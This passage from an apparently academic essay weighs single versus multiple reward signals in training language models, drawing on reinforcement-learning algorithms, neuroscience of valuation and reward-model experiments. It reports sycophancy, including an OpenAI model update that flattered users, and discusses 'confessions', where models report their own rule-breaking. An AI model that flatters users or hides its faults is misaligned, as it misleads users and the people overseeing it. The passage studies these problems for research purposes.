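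Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal puts a candid reply 3 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of two changes moves the balance 2 points towards flattery. The candid reply stays 1 point ahead after either change alone but falls 1 point behind after both, even though nobody intended that result.

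OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one by one, so how much the new signal contributed is uncertain. If the explanation is right, the model was trained on several aims rather than one, and their combined score had drifted. A separate measure of sycophancy would probably have revealed the drift, even if OpenAI had used it only for testing and not as a reward.

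### An incomplete score or a merged one

These cases are weaker evidence against scalar rewards than they first appear, because in the experiments on sales, warmth and persuasion, the researchers trained the models for one aim and did not reward accuracy. A vector reward that listed only persuasion and sales would also leave out accuracy.

Silver and colleagues could therefore say that the developers used the wrong number. A score that included accuracy, or that tracked listeners long enough to detect lost trust, might have produced a better speaker. Vamplew and colleagues could answer that merging the aims causes trouble even when the score includes all of them, because the agent can't learn from a single score which aim a reply served. To test that answer, researchers have to compare models trained on the same objectives with and without merging them.

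### Scaling each reward separately

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, a model writes a group of replies to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The result, called the reply's *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that reply. Developers with several rewards usually add them together before this calculation.

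Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that adding rewards together before normalizing them can hide the difference between meeting one aim and meeting two. Suppose a reply earns 1 for being honest and 1 for being kind, and the model writes two replies, the first of which is neither. If the second is only honest, the totals are 0 and 1. If it is both honest and kind, they are 0 and 2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into −0.71 and 0.71, so the model gets no more encouragement for managing both than for managing one. GDPO instead calculates an advantage for each reward separately and then adds the advantages, which gives 1.41 to the reply that is both honest and kind and 0.71 to the reply that is only honest.

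A weighted sum still enters, but at a later point:

A = w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ,

where A₁ is a reply's advantage on the first reward and w₁ is the weight on it. Merging can therefore still hide a conflict. Suppose two replies are honest but unkind and a third is kind but dishonest. All three have a total of 1, so GRPO learns nothing from them. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages in a case like this. It does so for each reward, but with equal weights they cancel exactly when GDPO adds them, because whatever a reply gains on honesty it loses on kindness. The model again has no reason to prefer any of the three.

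Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. The mathematics experiment is the most useful here because it sets correctness against brevity, one of Grice's maxims. A model earned 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Brevity was much easier to learn, so the models first became brief and less accurate. Halving the weight on brevity hardly changed how often they exceeded the limit.

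In another version, the researchers rewarded brevity only in correct answers. This resembles Grice's suggestion that his other maxims might apply only once a speaker has been truthful. A designer could reward kindness only in true replies in the same way, and the reward would still be a single number.

Together, the two changes give four ways to train the same model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with seven billion parameters. The average covers five tests, including AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

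| Which short answers earn the brevity reward | Method | AIME: correct | AIME: over the limit | Average correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| All | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| All | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| Only correct ones | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| Only correct ones | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

On AIME, a better formula for the reward and separate scaling each raised accuracy by about 3 points, and the two together raised it by 7.5. Across all five tests, the better formula made no difference with GRPO, separate scaling alone added 0.6 points, and the combination added 2. Both explanations therefore seem partly right for this task. The developers' formula was poor, and adding the rewards too early also lowered accuracy. However, the differences outside AIME are small, and more answers ran over the limit with the better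 formula.

### Keeping the directions apart

Another way to keep objectives apart is to look at how each would change the model. At any point in training, an algorithm can calculate the small adjustment to the model's parameters that would improve a given objective fastest. Training on a weighted sum averages these adjustments, and the average can improve one objective while making another worse.

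Suppose the adjustments for quality and conciseness are equally large but point 120 degrees apart, and their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A small step along the weighted average improves quality by 0.70 units and worsens conciseness by 0.20. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches near the weighted average for the direction that gives the worse-off objective its best result. If the search can move away from the average by up to 40% of the average's length, as in some of the paper's experiments, the new step improves quality by 0.56 units and conciseness by 0.09.

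This correction can favour the objective that the user cares less about, so Chen and colleagues cap each objective's share of the correction at the weight the user gave it. They call their method reward-free because it learns directly from people's comparisons of replies, without a separate reward model.

Researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,858 pairs of summaries. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was also the longer one, so quality and conciseness favoured different summaries. When the two objectives had unequal weights, ordinary training on their weighted sum generally improved the more heavily weighted one and worsened the other, while the new method improved both. The new method also achieved better combinations of quality and faithfulness to the original post.

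The advantage was smaller when the aims were helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1 judged the replies and was told to put harmlessness first. With the two aims weighted equally, the new method's replies won between 47% and 71% of the time in eight comparisons with older methods. In three of the eight, they lost slightly more often than they won.

This method also uses the weighted sum, which provides the direction from which its search starts. Chen and colleagues prove that wherever training settles, no tiny adjustment would improve the sum at a noticeable rate. Ordinary training on the sum also aims for such a point. But a language model has a vast number of these points, some much better than others, and the route training takes helps determine which one it reaches.

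A defender of scalar rewards can therefore accept the result, since one number still describes what the designer wants. The result counts against using that number as the only training signal. It supports Vamplew and colleagues' practical advice to give an agent the separate scores, but not the stronger claim that a single reward could not produce the abilities they describe.

### A separate reward for honesty

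A designer can also reward honesty in a text separate from the answer. OpenAI researchers have tried this with what they call confessions. After answering, a model writes an account of whether it followed its instructions. Only the account's honesty determines its reward, and admitting a fault does not change the reward for the answer.

Suppose a man earns 3 for a pitch if he exaggerates and 1 if he doesn't, plus another 1 if he then describes the pitch honestly. If he lost the 3 by admitting an exaggeration, he would get 1 for exaggerating and admitting it but 3 for exaggerating and denying it, so he would deny it. If the two rewards don't affect each other, he gets 4 for exaggerating and admitting it, 3 for exaggerating and denying it, and 2 for being honest throughout, so he does best to exaggerate and then admit it.

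The separate reward makes the account honest but does not change the pitch. His colleague benefits only if she, or someone who can correct him, reads the account. The method also needs a judge who can recognise an honest account, although when the account contains an admission, the judge at least knows which claim to check.

Confessions don't show that an agent needs a vector reward. The man would make the same choices if he received only the total for the pitch and the account, as he did in the example. He has no incentive to lie in the account, whether or not the rewards are added together.

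### What would separate the explanations

Researchers could train copies of one model in three ways to test whether accuracy declines because a score omits it or because a score merges it with other aims. One copy would receive a score for persuasion alone, another a single number combining persuasion and accuracy, and the third those two scores separately. The researchers would keep the data, judges and computing power the same, and try several weights and formulas for combining the scores.

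If omission is the problem, the copy trained only on persuasion should become less accurate. The copy trained on a well-chosen combination should stay accurate, and separate scores should bring no lasting advantage. If merging is the problem, every formula for combining the scores should reduce accuracy, and keeping the scores separate should prevent the loss.

None of the experiments above makes this full comparison. Chen and colleagues compared ways of training on the same objectives, but did not study persuasion or trust. Liu and colleagues came closest, because they varied both the formula and the point at which they combined the rewards, but they tested whether mathematical answers were correct and short, which a program can easily check.

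Accuracy in political conversation is harder to score, but perhaps still feasible. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Testing trust would take longer, because researchers would have to bring the same listeners back after they had learned which claims were false and check whether they still believed the speaker.

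## Whether separate aims must exist inside the speaker

Even if researchers knew which training signal produces the more honest speaker, they wouldn't know what that speaker had learned to represent. An agent might keep the aims separate internally after training on one reward, or blend them after training on two. The evidence comes from animals, human brains, chatbots' word choices and the networks that score chatbots' replies.

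### One criterion and many drives

Evolution is the usual example of a single criterion, reproduction, producing many drives. Vamplew and colleagues point out that even a narrow drive can have several parts. How much an animal values salt at a given moment depends on its taste receptors, signals from what it has swallowed, and sensors that track the concentration of its blood.

Both sides can use this example to support their view. Silver and colleagues can say that a single criterion was enough to produce all these drives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the criterion acted on genes over many generations, while each animal learns during its life from several rewards that its genes already set up. On their account, evolution supplied these rewards, much as a designer gives an agent a vector reward. The example therefore leaves open whether one agent with one reward would develop several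 drives by itself.

Vamplew and colleagues argue for building in several rewards partly because an agent with only one would have to modify its own internal structure to develop others. This seems a weak reason for neural networks, since training changes their internal connections at every step. Evolution suggests a better one. A drive can persist after it stops serving the criterion that produced it, as when people overeat sweet food. If training for support gave the man with the plan a drive to be trusted, he might stay honest in his last week at work. But the same training could instead give him a taste for applause, and he would then flatter people even when it lost him support. A designer who relies on one reward can't choose which of these drives develops.

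Vamplew and colleagues also argue that no single reward could cover both pain and hunger, because an animal must respond to pain immediately but can put off eating for hours or days. I don't think this follows. If an untreated injury lowered the animal's one reward much faster than a missed meal did, the animal would learn to deal with the injury first.

### A common currency in the brain

Many neuroscientists think that the brain values different goods on a single scale, a "common currency", and picks the option with the highest value. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) reviews the evidence. Activity in two regions, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, rises with the value of what people are offered, whether that is food, money, attractive faces, social gains or moral outcomes. This activity also predicts how people trade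 some of these goods for others. The literature is large enough that *The valuation system* (2013) pooled 206 brain-imaging studies of subjective value.

But a brain region that responds to both food and money need not measure their value. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out that overlapping responses are consistent with a common currency but don't prove it, and that research on rewards alone can't separate value from salience, or how much something matters. A large prize and a large fine both matter a lot, but only the prize is good. *Under construction*, a review of research on the frontal lobes, draws a related distinction between a single scale that only describes people's choices well and one that also exists in the brain as a code that produces those choices.

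Vamplew and colleagues accept that a common currency may exist in the prefrontal cortex, but object that the relative values of different rewards keep changing. Food is worth more to someone who is hungry, and water to someone who is thirsty. A single fixed rule can still produce these changing values. Suppose a person's discomfort is the square of her hunger plus the square of her thirst. If her hunger is 4 and her thirst is 2, a snack that reduces hunger by 1 lowers her discomfort by 7 (from 20 to 13), while a drink that reduces thirst by 1 lowers it by only 3. If her hunger were 2 and her thirst 4, the same rule would give the drink a value of 7 and the snack a value of 3. Similarly, a fixed rule could make a kind word worth more when a friend is upset.

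The psychologists Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, go further and deny that there is any universal scale. They think people compare options by whichever standard matters at the time, which they call a covering value. Suppose a university committee must choose between a widely cited researcher and a better teacher. It can rank the two as researchers or as teachers, but on this view there is no scale of "academic quality" on which to trade citations against teaching. The committee has to pick one standard, or count the standards on which each candidate is better.

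Part of their evidence is that the amount people will pay for pain relief depends heavily on how much money they have available. This is consistent with a common scale if each extra pound matters less to someone who has more money. A more telling test would be whether a large gain on one standard can make up for a small loss on another. The guest should be willing to tell a small untruth for the sake of enough kindness if he weighs kindness and honesty on one scale, but not if he is judging his replies tonight by honesty alone.

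Dopamine, the brain chemical most often associated with reward, doesn't settle the matter either. The brain releases it when a reward is better than expected, so it seems to signal an error in prediction rather than the reward itself. An agent with a single reward also learns from such errors, so this is evidence for neither side. Vamplew and colleagues also cite Byrnes's model of the brain, which has separate dopamine signals for basic goals, for movements and for a kind of learning that corrects the brain towards a right answer. If that model is right, the brain has several teaching signals, though it could still combine what it learns from them when choosing what to do.

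Sripada points out that an agent can use a common currency while it learns without using one when it acts. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent can learn from its wins and losses to play each move a third of the time. It then needs only those three probabilities to play, and they don't represent the value of any move. Critics of the common currency, including the neuroscientists Hayden and Niv, regard this as choosing without value. Sripada answers that the wins and losses served as value during training. GRPO and similar algorithms train language models in this way, by directly adjusting the probabilities of replies. So a chatbot trained on a single reward need not calculate that reward, or anything like it, when it speaks.

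Little of the brain research concerns speech. Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, did scan people as they listened to spoken descriptions of lotteries, and found that part of the prefrontal cortex tracked a lottery's value whether people heard about it or saw it. But these people were choosing between a lottery and a safe option, while the guest has to choose words whose value depends on how someone else will interpret them.

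### Weights fitted to chatbots

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, by Sonia Murthy and colleagues, tests language models on scenarios from the 2020 study of polite speech. The prompt gives the speaker's true opinion as one to five stars, and the model picks one of the eight remarks that people chose from in that study. Murthy and colleagues also asked each model which remarks were true of which ratings, then found the weights on informing, kindness and self-presentation that best reproduced its choices.

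The researchers tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no reasoning before the answer, a little, or a moderate amount. They scored the models on a scale from 0 (wanting to look purely kind) to 1 (wanting to look purely informative). Without any instructions about goals, models that reasoned a little scored 0.23 higher than those that didn't reason, and models that reasoned a moderate amount scored 0.21 higher. But the paper lists different models with and without reasoning, such as o4-mini and GPT-4o respectively, so the rise could come from other differences in how the companies trained them.

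Murthy and colleagues then told the models to be informative, to make someone feel good, or to do both. The models' weight on informing changed with these goals much as it does in people, but the other two weights did not. People who are asked to make someone feel good put more weight on kindness and less on self-presentation. In models given the same goal, mainly the weight on self-presentation rose, while the weight on informing fell. Murthy and colleagues suggest that wanting to look kind without giving much weight to kindness or information is a signature of sycophancy. This pattern became stronger when the models did a little reasoning. They haven't yet tried the measure on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic, which would be a good test of it.

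The goals also changed the models' behaviour much more than they change people's. The wording may explain some of the difference, because the prompt included an instruction to make someone feel good "rather than give informative feedback".

To see how such weights arise, Murthy and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, on two sets of comparisons between replies. UltraFeedback emphasises honesty and following instructions, while HH-RLHF emphasises helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained each model on each dataset with two algorithms, making eight combinations, and measured the weights at regular points. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led to more weight on informing and HH-RLHF to more on kindness, but the starting model mattered more than the choice of dataset. Qwen put more weight on informing than Llama did, whatever the data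 and algorithm. A designer who chooses a reward is therefore adjusting a speaker that already has tendencies.

None of this proves that the models contain three aims. The fitting method always returns three weights that add up to 1, whatever kind of speaker made the choices. Suppose a guest with no aims comments on a bad cake by drawing a slip from a jar in which 52 slips say "terrible" and 48 say "not amazing". In the earlier calculation, a speaker who weighed informing and kindness equally gave these replies in the same proportions. A researcher who fitted that model to the guest's replies would conclude that he valued informing and kindness about equally.

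If the fitted settings also predict choices in new cases, there is less reason to worry that the speaker has no separate aims, because a speaker with stock replies would not vary them to suit the case. Murthy and colleagues tested their fitted settings on choices they had held back. The average error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for settings picked at random. The fitted settings therefore capture something regular about the models' behaviour, though halving the error is a modest success. A rule such as "soften bad news with a negation" might predict the same choices without any separate aims. To find out what produces the choices, researchers have to look inside a model and change something there.

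### Inside the models that score replies

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) did this with reward models, training some on comparisons about helpfulness, some on comparisons about harmlessness and some on both. They trained each kind three times from each of six starting models, which produced 54 reward models, all small by current standards. The tests below measure how often the models gave the higher score to the right reply.

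| Right reply | Trained for harmlessness | Trained for helpfulness | Trained for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a dangerous request | 96% | 0.2% | 42% |
| Refuse a harmful request (XSTest) | 99% | 12% | 86% |
| Answer a safe request that sounds alarming (XSTest) | 6% | 91% | 64% |

Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise that the models trained for both aims often did worse than the better specialist. On average, they got only 62% of the harmlessness cases and 57% of the helpfulness cases that at least one specialist got right. But each specialist does well on some tests because it favours the same kind of reply almost every time. The harmlessness models nearly always prefer a refusal, which is wrong for half of what XSTest tests. Averaged over the two XSTest rows, the specialists score 52% and 51%, which is about chance, and the models trained for both aims score 75%. These models lost some accuracy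 on each aim, but they also learned something about when each should take priority.

To locate the aims within the network, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the 10% of neurons, the network's basic units, that were most active on each kind of data, then switched them off. In the harmlessness models, accuracy fell by 12 points on harmlessness tests and rose slightly on helpfulness tests. In the helpfulness models, it fell by 7 points on helpfulness tests and rose by about 5 on harmlessness tests. They conclude that the neurons for each aim also suppress the other aim.

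Much of this may have a simpler explanation, which is that a model that has lost important neurons chooses more randomly, and random choice improves a model that was almost always wrong. After the harmlessness models lost their neurons, their accuracy moved towards chance on all eight harmlessness tests. On XSTest, it fell from 99% to 71% where they should refuse and rose from 6% to 33% where they should answer, so both figures moved closer to the 50% expected from guessing. Tanwar and Atanasova also found that the scores for good and bad replies moved closer together, as one would expect if the models had become less decisive.

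The neurons for the two aims overlapped substantially. About half of the neurons picked out in either specialist appeared in both, compared with 30% for neurons drawn at random from the same layers. In the models trained for both aims, switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off the neurons that belonged to only one aim lowered it by about 1 point or less.

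Shared neurons could mean that both aims rely on the same information, such as what the user is asking for, or that the aims use the same neurons in incompatible ways. To find out, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activity of these neurons from each specialist into the models trained for both aims, and recorded whether the two specialists' activity changed accuracy in the same direction (+1) or in opposite directions (−1). On harmlessness tests the average was −0.5, against +0.375 for random neurons, so the two specialists' activity usually had opposite effects. On helpfulness tests the average was −0.04, against +0.09 for random neurons, which is too close to zero to mean much.

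These experiments are better evidence about internal aims than fitted weights are, because the researchers changed the network and watched what happened. They found that two aims affect the score mostly through the same neurons, so the network has neither one undivided preference nor a separate part for each aim. But reward models only score replies, and a chatbot trained on those scores might be organised differently. The researchers did not look for persuasion, trust or tact.

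### A separate network for each need

A designer could keep aims from interfering with each other by giving each its own network. Dulberg and colleagues tested this in 2023 with simulated agents that had to satisfy several bodily needs at once. They compared a single network, which learned from a combined measure of success, with a set of modules, each of which learned how useful every action was for one need. The modular agent added up the modules' estimates and took the action with the highest total. Modular agents coped better as the number of needs grew and when the environment changed. They also explored more without being programmed to, because when a need became urgent, its module's estimates would outweigh the others and send the agent somewhere new.

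This supports Vamplew's position on how to build an agent that learns well, although the agent still reduces everything to one total before it acts. It is less clear that the design would suit speech. Hunger and thirst depend on different things in the world, so their modules can work separately. But informing a friend and sparing her feelings both depend on how she will interpret the words. Separate modules would each have to learn this, or share a part that learned it, where the aims could interfere again.

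### What would count as several aims

The friend who asks about her cake doesn't need to know how the guest's mind is built. For her, he has several aims if thinking of him that way helps her predict what he will say and decide how far to believe it. Thinking of the jar of slips that way doesn't help once she mentions the wedding, because the slips stay the same. It could help with a guest who relies on a trained sense of what is fitting, if that sense responds to weddings, moods and everything else that changes what honesty and kindness require.

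A designer needs more than this, because she wants to change one aim without affecting the other and to know that the change will hold in conversations she hasn't tested. Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed reward models don't separate the two aims enough for her. Their scores respond to both helpfulness and harmlessness, but she could not turn either down by switching off the neurons that matter most to it. A chatbot that takes the weight of each aim from the prompt comes closer to what she needs, even if nobody knows where in the network the aims are represented.

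A theorist wants to know what causes the guest's reply. Suppose the theorist could make him believe that his friend would see through a hint, without changing how hurt he expected her to be, and could also change only the expected hurt. If the first change led him to choose a different reply, and the second altered his choice in the way we would expect if he were being kind, the theorist would have good reason to say that he represents his friend's beliefs and feelings separately. Researchers can't make these changes cleanly in a person's brain, but they could attempt it in a language model.

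Sutton could answer even that experiment. A guest might estimate his friend's beliefs and feelings separately but care about both only because he wants to be invited back. The theorist would also have to remove that motive, for example by telling the guest that his friend is moving abroad tomorrow, and see whether he still tries to be honest and kind. A speaker with one ultimate aim may need separate estimates to pursue it well, so finding those estimates wouldn't prove that he has more than one ultimate aim.
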